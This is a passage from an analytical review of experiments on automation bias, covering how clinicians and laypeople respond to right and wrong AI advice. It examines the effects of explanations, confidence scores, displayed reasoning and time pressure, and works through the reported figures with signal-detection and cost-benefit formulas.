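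Two 2021 experiments measured the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing what they believed was an AI's opinion. Right advice raised their accuracy on everyday cases from 73.6% to 86.8%. On a different set of cases, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 24 percentage points, yet they became more confident. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants for patients. Their choices scored 35.7% without advice, 38.4% with right advice and 29.9% with wrong advice, though the gain from right advice could have been due to chance.

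These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI has to be before showing its advice does more good than harm. If right advice raises a clinician's accuracy by *b* points, wrong advice lowers it by *h* points, and the AI is right in a proportion *r* of cases, then the advice helps on average when

$$r\,b > (1-r)\,h, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

For the general practitioners, *b* is 13.2 and *h* is 24, so the AI would have to be right about 65% of the time. For the antidepressant choices, the threshold is about 68%, but if the true benefit of right advice were zero, no level of accuracy would be enough. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole.

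#### Doctors with a flawed chatbot

A chatbot's answer is usually longer than a rating and comes with reasons. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could also use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it got very little of the benefit it could have offered.

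*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of how chatbot errors affect physicians' diagnoses, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

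| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the harm because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the adjusted loss on each was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 points in first-choice diagnosis. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

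The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so it can't show whether correct advice helped. It also can't show that the physicians deferred without thinking, since some may have found a plausible but false argument convincing. Because everyone received the same 20 hours of training, the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm, only that this amount didn't prevent it.

#### An accurate AI in ordinary use

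Planted errors make wrong advice much more common than it would be with a good system. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) suggests what happens with a more accurate AI. Clinicians made a diagnosis from images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, which raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points.

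In 499 of the assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches were correct. They rejected the AI's answer in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in 33 of those. If each image had one right diagnosis, clinicians accepted at least 84% of the AI's right recommendations and at most 33% of its wrong ones. Their d′ was therefore at least 1.4, well above the value of about 0.4 in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

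These clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have helped them notice the AI's errors. In 33 of the 46 cases where clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis, the AI had given that same diagnosis, so deferring to its answer can't explain the harm in those cases.

### Does expertise protect clinicians?

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but still got more than half wrong.

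In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) warn against generalising from this. They point out that in Mosier and colleagues' cockpit experiment, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors. A pilot who has watched an autopilot work for thousands of hours has good reason to trust it, and may stop looking for the problems it misses.

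The word "experience" also covers both years in a profession and practice at a particular task. A doctor who has practised for 20 years may rarely have read a mammogram, while a younger colleague reads them every day. Years in a profession might make people more confident about disagreeing with a machine, but they need to be good at the task to disagree in the right cases. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters gained less than others from a nearly perfect AI, perhaps because they had the confidence without enough of the skill.

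The ear-disease study provides some evidence for this distinction. When professors of otology (ear medicine) disagreed with the AI, they accepted its diagnosis 65.8% of the time. Senior residents, doctors near the end of specialist training, accepted it 84.0% of the time, and junior residents 79.7%. When the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, they reached the correct one in 11 of 26 cases, about the same proportion as senior residents (14 of 30). Junior residents did so in 8 of 48. The professors rejected the AI more often than the senior residents did but were not noticeably better at choosing when to reject it, though the numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

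Specialists also gain less from correct advice, because they often already know the answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists in blood diseases. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, so the physicians whom the advice helped most were also the least able to tell when it was misleading.

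To separate skill from experience, researchers could test clinicians on similar cases without AI and then show them wrong AI advice. If unaided scores were better than years in practice at predicting how often clinicians resisted the advice, hospitals would have reason to choose reviewers by test scores instead of seniority. Dratsch and colleagues' figures can't separate the two, because the three groups scored almost the same after right suggestions, and those scores are little guide to how well each group would have done alone.

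### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians eventually notice an AI's mistakes when they see what happens to their patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

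The labels had no effect on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The table combines their average decisions and ratings with the recoveries expected from the programmed rates.

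| | Drug works: "highly sensitive" | Drug works: "less sensitive" | Drug useless: "highly sensitive" | Drug useless: "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated (of 30) | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated patients who recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Untreated patients who recovered | 0.6 of 3.2 | 2.7 of 13.3 | 4.6 of 6.5 | 13.3 of 19.0 |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
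| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the wrong labels led physicians to withhold it from many patients who would have benefited. If they had treated both groups of patients equally often, about five more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would have recovered. When the drug was useless, physicians gave it to more than half of all patients and thought it worked. No group of physicians saw accurate labels or no labels, so the experiments don't show how much good advice would have helped.

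The table suggests that the physicians kept believing the labels because their own decisions made the AI look right. They gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and so saw more of them recover after taking it. In the first experiment, about 19 did, compared with 12 in the other group, even though the recovery rate among treated patients was 70% in both groups.

In the second experiment, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug was useless. On average, each physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison. The ratings for this group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. The match could be a coincidence, but it would also occur if physicians looked at how often treated patients recovered and paid little attention to untreated ones.

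In the first experiment only, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated it as more reliable were no more influenced by its labels in deciding whom to treat. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automatic attitudes, which they didn't measure, might have guided the physicians' decisions, as the MODE model would predict.

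It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing about the disease and had no other way to distinguish one patient from another. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible reliance on an outside system. But following the labels was less reasonable in the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted the labels.

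The same team had found a similar pattern among ordinary internet users in 2025, so being a doctor seems to have given little protection. However, this is a hard test of expertise because nobody has clinical experience of an invented disease. The useful skill was drawing conclusions from treated and untreated patients, as researchers do in clinical trials. Vinas and colleagues think physicians with research training might do better, but they didn't test this.

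### Why experience may not reveal where the AI fails

Most clinicians get much worse feedback than the physicians in these experiments. A triage nurse usually hands the patient to colleagues, and the diagnosis may come hours later on another ward. A patient she wrongly sends home may go to a different hospital. A cancer that a radiologist misses may go undetected for a year or more, and by then the hospital may have updated the software.

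Even when a nurse does hear what happened, the outcome may not show whether the AI was right. If she accepts a recommendation that is too urgent, doctors see the patient quickly, the patient does well, and the early treatment seems to have worked. If she accepts one that isn't urgent enough, the patient may recover anyway. She gets a clear sign of a mistake only when the patient deteriorates in the waiting room. This feedback could make her more cautious about low-urgency recommendations, but it won't show her when the AI rates a case as too urgent.

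Feedback may have helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but they were solving reasoning puzzles with one right answer. Feedback is harder to interpret in medicine, where a single patient's recovery is very weak evidence that a drug works if many patients recover without it.

Without good feedback, a run of apparently correct recommendations can be misleading too. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were first shown ten correct AI suggestions. An AI that is right 90% of the time, independently in each case, would get ten in a row right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so ten correct suggestions don't prove that it almost never fails.

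Failures that affect only one kind of patient are even harder to notice. Suppose an AI rates one in five older patients with unusual heart-attack symptoms as less urgent than they are, and a nurse sees 50 such patients a year. If she accepts every recommendation, she repeats ten of the AI's mistakes. If she finds out what happened to one patient in ten, she will hear about only one of those mistakes on average, which isn't enough to tell a pattern from bad luck.

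## Do explanations make people think harder or agree more readily?

Patients' outcomes often come too late to tell a nurse that a recommendation was wrong, but an explanation arrives with the recommendation itself. If software recommends triage level 2 for an 81-year-old with a fever, the nurse might see one of these:

| Kind of explanation | What the nurse might see |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | "Main reasons: pulse of 128, age 81" |
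| Similar cases | Three earlier patients with the same symptoms, two of whom needed intensive care |
| Confidence score | "Level 2 (82% confident)" |
| Contrastive reasons | "With a pulse below 100, this patient would be level 3" |
| Language-model prose | A paragraph that argues from the patient's symptoms to level 2 |

On a scan or X-ray, highlighted features usually appear as a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the AI's output.

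Most of these explanations are meant to describe how the system reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanation usually gives reasons why the answer is correct instead, and these may have little to do with how the model produced it. The nurse can still check the explanation's claims against the patient's record.

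### Exposing mistakes or inspiring trust

An explanation can help people catch a mistake by giving them something to check. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. A doctor who saw that reason, and not just the prediction, would know not to rely on the model in a hospital where priests visit everyone.

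But people may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and so accept its answer without checking. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the explanation would then be a surface cue, like a speaker's job title.

If explanations help people spot mistakes, people should reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, which would raise their sensitivity (d′). If explanations only inspire trust, people should accept more of both, which would lower their criterion (c). An experiment can distinguish these effects only if some of the advice is wrong. In a 2024 study, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was right, so closer scrutiny and readier agreement would both have improved accuracy.

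### Do explanations add anything to a confidence score?

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short arguments for the logic questions, which the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves.

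On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted phrases reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as expected if explanations inspire trust. For book reviews, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

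The study also tested a contrastive explanation, which gave the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. In each set of reviews, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 it was least confident about, so people who were generally suspicious of it would have missed many right answers.

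Confidence scores were also useful for deciding which reviews to check. The AI made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. Someone with time to read only half the reviews carefully could have read those 25 and had a chance to catch seven of the eight mistakes.

That works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that the AI is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before using them. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that scores can be well calibrated for a whole population but misleading for a group within it. Suppose a lender's AI reports 90% confidence for 1,000 applicants and is right about 900 of them. If 100 of the applicants belong to a minority group, the AI could be right about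 only 60 of them and 840 of the other 900. A loan officer who skips high-confidence cases would miss the AI's 40 mistakes about the minority group.

Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding uncertain predictions from the decision-maker with showing them alongside a yellow warning flag. They prefer the flag on legal grounds but say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions, partly because people struggle to interpret uncertainty. For loans and reoffending, decision-makers who see a flag also can't look up the right answer, because the event the AI predicts hasn't happened yet.

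### The cost-benefit argument

Several earlier studies found that explanations reduced overreliance only when combined with cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that checking the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task itself. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against the potential benefit, though not necessarily consciously, and overreliance often results from that choice.

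This is much the same choice that recruiters face in Dell'Acqua's model, where checking always reveals the right decision. If the AI is right with probability *r*, a right decision is worth *V* more than a wrong one and checking costs *k*, then checking is better than simply accepting the recommendation when

$$(1-r)\,V > k$$

Checking also has to be better than ignoring the AI and doing the task alone. An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering *k*, but it changes a person's behaviour only if it makes checking worthwhile when it wasn't before.

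Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. This fits the argument, because people can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a route through it, while checking a route through a large maze is much less work than solving it.

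Written directions ("left, up, right…") reduced overreliance no more than giving no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group ever accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the formula predicts for a higher *V*.

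These experiments are good evidence that making explanations easier to check can reduce overreliance, but a route through a maze is an unusually good explanation. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI must be right. Most explanations in medicine or hiring don't prove that the AI is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to limit the role of trust, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not telling people how accurate it was. Their results therefore can't show how much a persuasive explanation would increase trust.

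### A quoted line and a heat map

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe penicillin, and an AI recommends a different antibiotic because the patient had a severe reaction to penicillin in 2019. Such recommendations are right 95% of the time, and the doctor would spend up to 100 minutes to avoid a wrong decision. Checking is therefore worth up to 5 minutes of her time (0.05 × 100). Reading the whole record to check would take 20 minutes, so she accepts the recommendation.

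If the AI quotes the line about the reaction and links to it, she can read it in context in 30 seconds. This is well worth doing because she may discover that the line describes the patient's mother. But the quotation only helps her check the evidence the AI used. She could still miss a later test that ruled out the allergy if the AI missed it too.

Now suppose the AI reports pneumonia on an X-ray and a heat map highlights the lower left lung. The map shows which area influenced the AI, but not whether the cloudy patch there is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. To find out, the doctor has to read the X-ray much as she would have without the map. If the map cuts the time this takes from 8 minutes to 7, checking still isn't worthwhile when its benefit justifies only 5 minutes of her time. The map could expose a mistake if it highlighted something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner,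 but it can also look sensible when the diagnosis is wrong.

Studies of image explanations have mostly found little benefit. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested them with clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. It also reports that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased AI.

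A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They read 82.5% of the scans correctly on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The heat map added about seven correct readings out of 875, which could easily be chance.

### Both effects in one experiment

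In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both effects of explanations at once. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

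The researchers were mainly interested in harmful switches, in which people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They used a statistical model to estimate the strength of each link between the ratings and these switches. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches if their trust and sense of responsibility stayed the same. But they also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more harmful switches:

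$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.796 \times 0.265}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.664 \times 0.327}_{\text{through responsibility}} \approx 0.173$$

Overall, people who found the AI transparent made more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people notice mistakes but can also make them less vigilant.

The experiment doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not trust or responsibility. Someone who had already switched to the AI's answer several times might have justified those switches by rating the AI as competent. The explanations also had little effect. They raised perceived transparency by 0.192 in the model, which implies an effect on harmful switches of only about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173). The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful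 switches was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200 people.

Matschak and colleagues also emphasise that they found clear effects of trust and responsibility only for harmful switches. But the total link between perceived transparency and helpful switches was 0.174, almost identical to the link with harmful switches. The simplest reading is that people who found the AI transparent switched to its answers more often, whether the switch was helpful or harmful.

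The AI was also right only half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. On average, people made 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones, so they would have done better without the AI.

### When a chatbot gives reasons

Language models can explain almost any answer fluently, including wrong ones. Kim and colleagues asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last two columns are calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to the average results.

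| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

(A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

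Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept any answer, while sources made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so people could check the chatbot's answer against something other than its own explanation.

Most participants, however, never clicked on a source (189 of 308). When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Answering took about two minutes with a click and one without, and everyone received the same fee whether or not they were right, so the cost-benefit argument would predict few clicks.

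#### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

Some systems display step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, though *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products such as ChatGPT often hide these steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice mistakes in such reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with a chain of thought that the researchers had either left intact or altered to include a mistake.

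When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69.0% of people reported an error, compared with 66.3% when it included an invented detail and only 39.4% when it left out an important step. These rates somewhat overstate how well people notice errors, because the researchers asked them directly whether there was one, and 15.5% reported an error in reasoning that had none. Park and colleagues also found that omissions, which people spotted least often, were the most common mistake in the reasoning that AI models produce on their own.

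People can answer "yes" without finding the right mistake, too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which people also have to pick the step that contains the error.

Park and colleagues' experiment is close to the test for deliberation that follows from Petty and Cacioppo's model, and people responded to the quality of the arguments. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the AI's verdict was 4.21 when the reasoning was intact. It fell only to 4.00 when a step was missing, but to 3.52 when the reasoning contained a contradiction and 3.38 when it contained an invented detail.

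People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that agreement discourages scrutiny. But noticing an error is also a good reason to disagree, and people answered the question about errors first.

Wording mattered too. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 40%, but did not change how much they said they trusted the AI. People may have read confident reasoning less critically, or they may just have been more reluctant to call it wrong.

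#### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable result for language-model explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and images. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

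Radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning than when working alone. A single diagnosis from GPT-4 raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of diagnoses by 2.5, though either of these gains could be chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists see when GPT-4 was wrong.

The results don't support that explanation very well. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. The rate was about the same when GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, at 25.0% if its brief explanation was correct and 30.6% if it wasn't. The reasoning group also had better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this. But the researchers found no significant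 effect when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though they note that this excluded cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

The list of five seems to have made wrong advice harder to resist. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4 made mistakes on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so some of the difference may come from which cases it got wrong.

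### Does the cost-benefit argument explain the failures?

The argument accounts for many of the null results. The Dutch officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment read that suspects often flee by motorway, which gave them nothing to check in the case at hand. Some participants in Mehrotra and colleagues' study accepted the AI's answer because its explanation was too much work to follow. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted phrases couldn't save them much time. Lack of motivation is a less likely reason there, because copying the AI wouldn't have earned them the full bonus for accuracy.

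But Kim and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, whereas the formula implies that an explanation that doesn't make checking quicker should have no effect. The formula can allow for this finding if *r* is a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy. If a fluent paragraph raises the doctor's estimate from 95% to 99%, the benefit of checking falls from 5 minutes to 1. She should still click on a quoted line that takes 30 seconds to read, but she has even less reason to spend 7 minutes on an X-ray with a heat map.

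With this change, the argument could explain almost any result after the fact, since a researcher can always suppose that an explanation raised trust more than it reduced the effort of checking. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how long checking takes and how accurate people think the AI is, and then predict who will check.

Some of Kim and colleagues' results are hard to explain by the effort of checking. Three of the chatbot's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Checking would have taken seconds, but they may not have cared enough to do it for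 a fixed fee, in which case paying for right answers should help. Or they may not have noticed that there was anything to check, in which case underlining the two numbers should help more than paying, as colouring the route blue did in the mazes.

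## Does more time lead to more deliberation?

Some checks take seconds, such as comparing two numbers in a chatbot's answer. Others take minutes that a busy triage nurse doesn't have. Giving people more time could therefore lead to more deliberation, but how much more probably depends on what was limiting their time and whether they want to use the extra minutes for checking.

### Deadlines, queues and pauses

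A deadline on each case limits how long a triage nurse can spend on any one patient. If she must choose a triage level within three minutes and a proper check takes five, she can't finish the check, even when the waiting room is empty.

A heavy caseload sets no such limit. She can spend ten minutes on one patient, but everyone behind him then waits ten minutes longer. In the cost-benefit argument, this delay adds to *k*, the cost of checking. If a check takes *t* minutes, *n* other patients are waiting and each minute of delay costs *c* per patient, then, leaving mental effort aside,

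$$k = (n+1)\,c\,t$$

A two-minute check adds two minutes to patients' total waiting time when there is only one patient, and 42 minutes when 20 others are in the queue. The same nurse could therefore sensibly check a recommendation at 3 a.m., when the queue is short, and accept the same recommendation unchecked at 6 p.m., when it is long.

An enforced pause sets a minimum decision time instead of a maximum. If the software won't let a user accept a recommendation for 30 seconds, checking it during the pause takes mental effort but no extra time. But the user can also spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else. The MODE model predicts that people without much motivation will leave spare time unused, which would explain why removing the 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's second experiment hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers.

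### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a test can miss a mutation if there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. They first worked without AI and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and often far off for the rest.

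| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The third row counts an estimate as correct if it falls on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), the expert had been correct alone but followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the expert had been wrong alone but followed the AI to the correct side. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but more of them moved to the wrong side of 25% than to the correct side.

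The 7% figure understates how often experts who were initially right followed wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But it may also count changes that the AI didn't cause. Everyone did the unaided round first, and nobody did the task twice without AI, so some experts might have switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one anyway when they saw an image again.

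Wrong advice overturned a right judgement equally often with and without the countdown, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the true rate could still have risen or fallen by about four percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, since the average error was 8.4 points larger with the countdown. They didn't test this difference for significance, and it is only about 1.35 times its standard error, assuming the cases are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

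#### How far the AI's figure pulled them

The last two rows of the table concern anchoring, which is being pulled towards a number that one has seen. Rosbach and colleagues treated each final estimate as a weighted average:

$$\text{final} = (1-w) \times \text{own first estimate} + w \times \text{AI's estimate}$$

This is the formula for the weight of advice, rearranged. If an expert first estimated 40% and the AI gives 20%, her final estimate is 31.8% when *w* is 0.41 and 30.4% when it is 0.48. In practice, the researchers let the two weights vary separately and allowed for some experts generally giving higher estimates than others. The weight on the AI was larger with the countdown, but in this example the difference changes her final estimate by only 1.4 percentage points.

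The model probably overstates the AI's influence. Suppose an expert's first estimate for an image is far too low, but she looks more carefully in the second round and gets close to the truth. If the AI was also close, the model attributes her improvement to the AI even if she ignored its recommendation. The countdown could make this worse, because hurried first estimates are less reliable and so predict the final ones less well.

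A second measure has a similar weakness, because it ignores whether an expert moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it. Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance each expert moved from her first estimate by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the AI's estimate. An expert who goes from 30% to 20% when the AI gives 50% still scores 0.25, despite moving away from the AI. The score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = .017), but more erratic estimates under time pressure could raise it without any extra reliance on the AI.

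The researchers recruited a small sample from their own professional network. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the experiment, states that the experts were unpaid. Pathologists normally make this estimate at a glance, so ten seconds may not have restricted them much. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that the pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens, which a countdown on each image doesn't reproduce.

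### A timer that people could ignore

Time pressure had a clearer effect on a task that takes over a minute. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also named a symptom that led to its choice, which people could check against the rules.

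In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Some people saw the AI's recommendation with the question, and others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

| | Accuracy score, no timer | Accuracy score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
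|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Person answers first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

(The accuracy score gives half a point for the second-best medicine. Overreliance is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.)

When the AI's recommendation was shown first, the timer raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, as one would expect if less time meant less deliberation. But the accuracy score fell by only 0.03, and people worked nearly twice as fast. At these average rates, a person without a timer would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes and score 12 points, while a person with one would treat 29 and score almost 22. The person with the timer would also lose about twice as many points to poor choices. Whether the timer improves the overall result depends on how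 bad a mistake is and on what happens to the aliens left untreated.

#### Giving the time back

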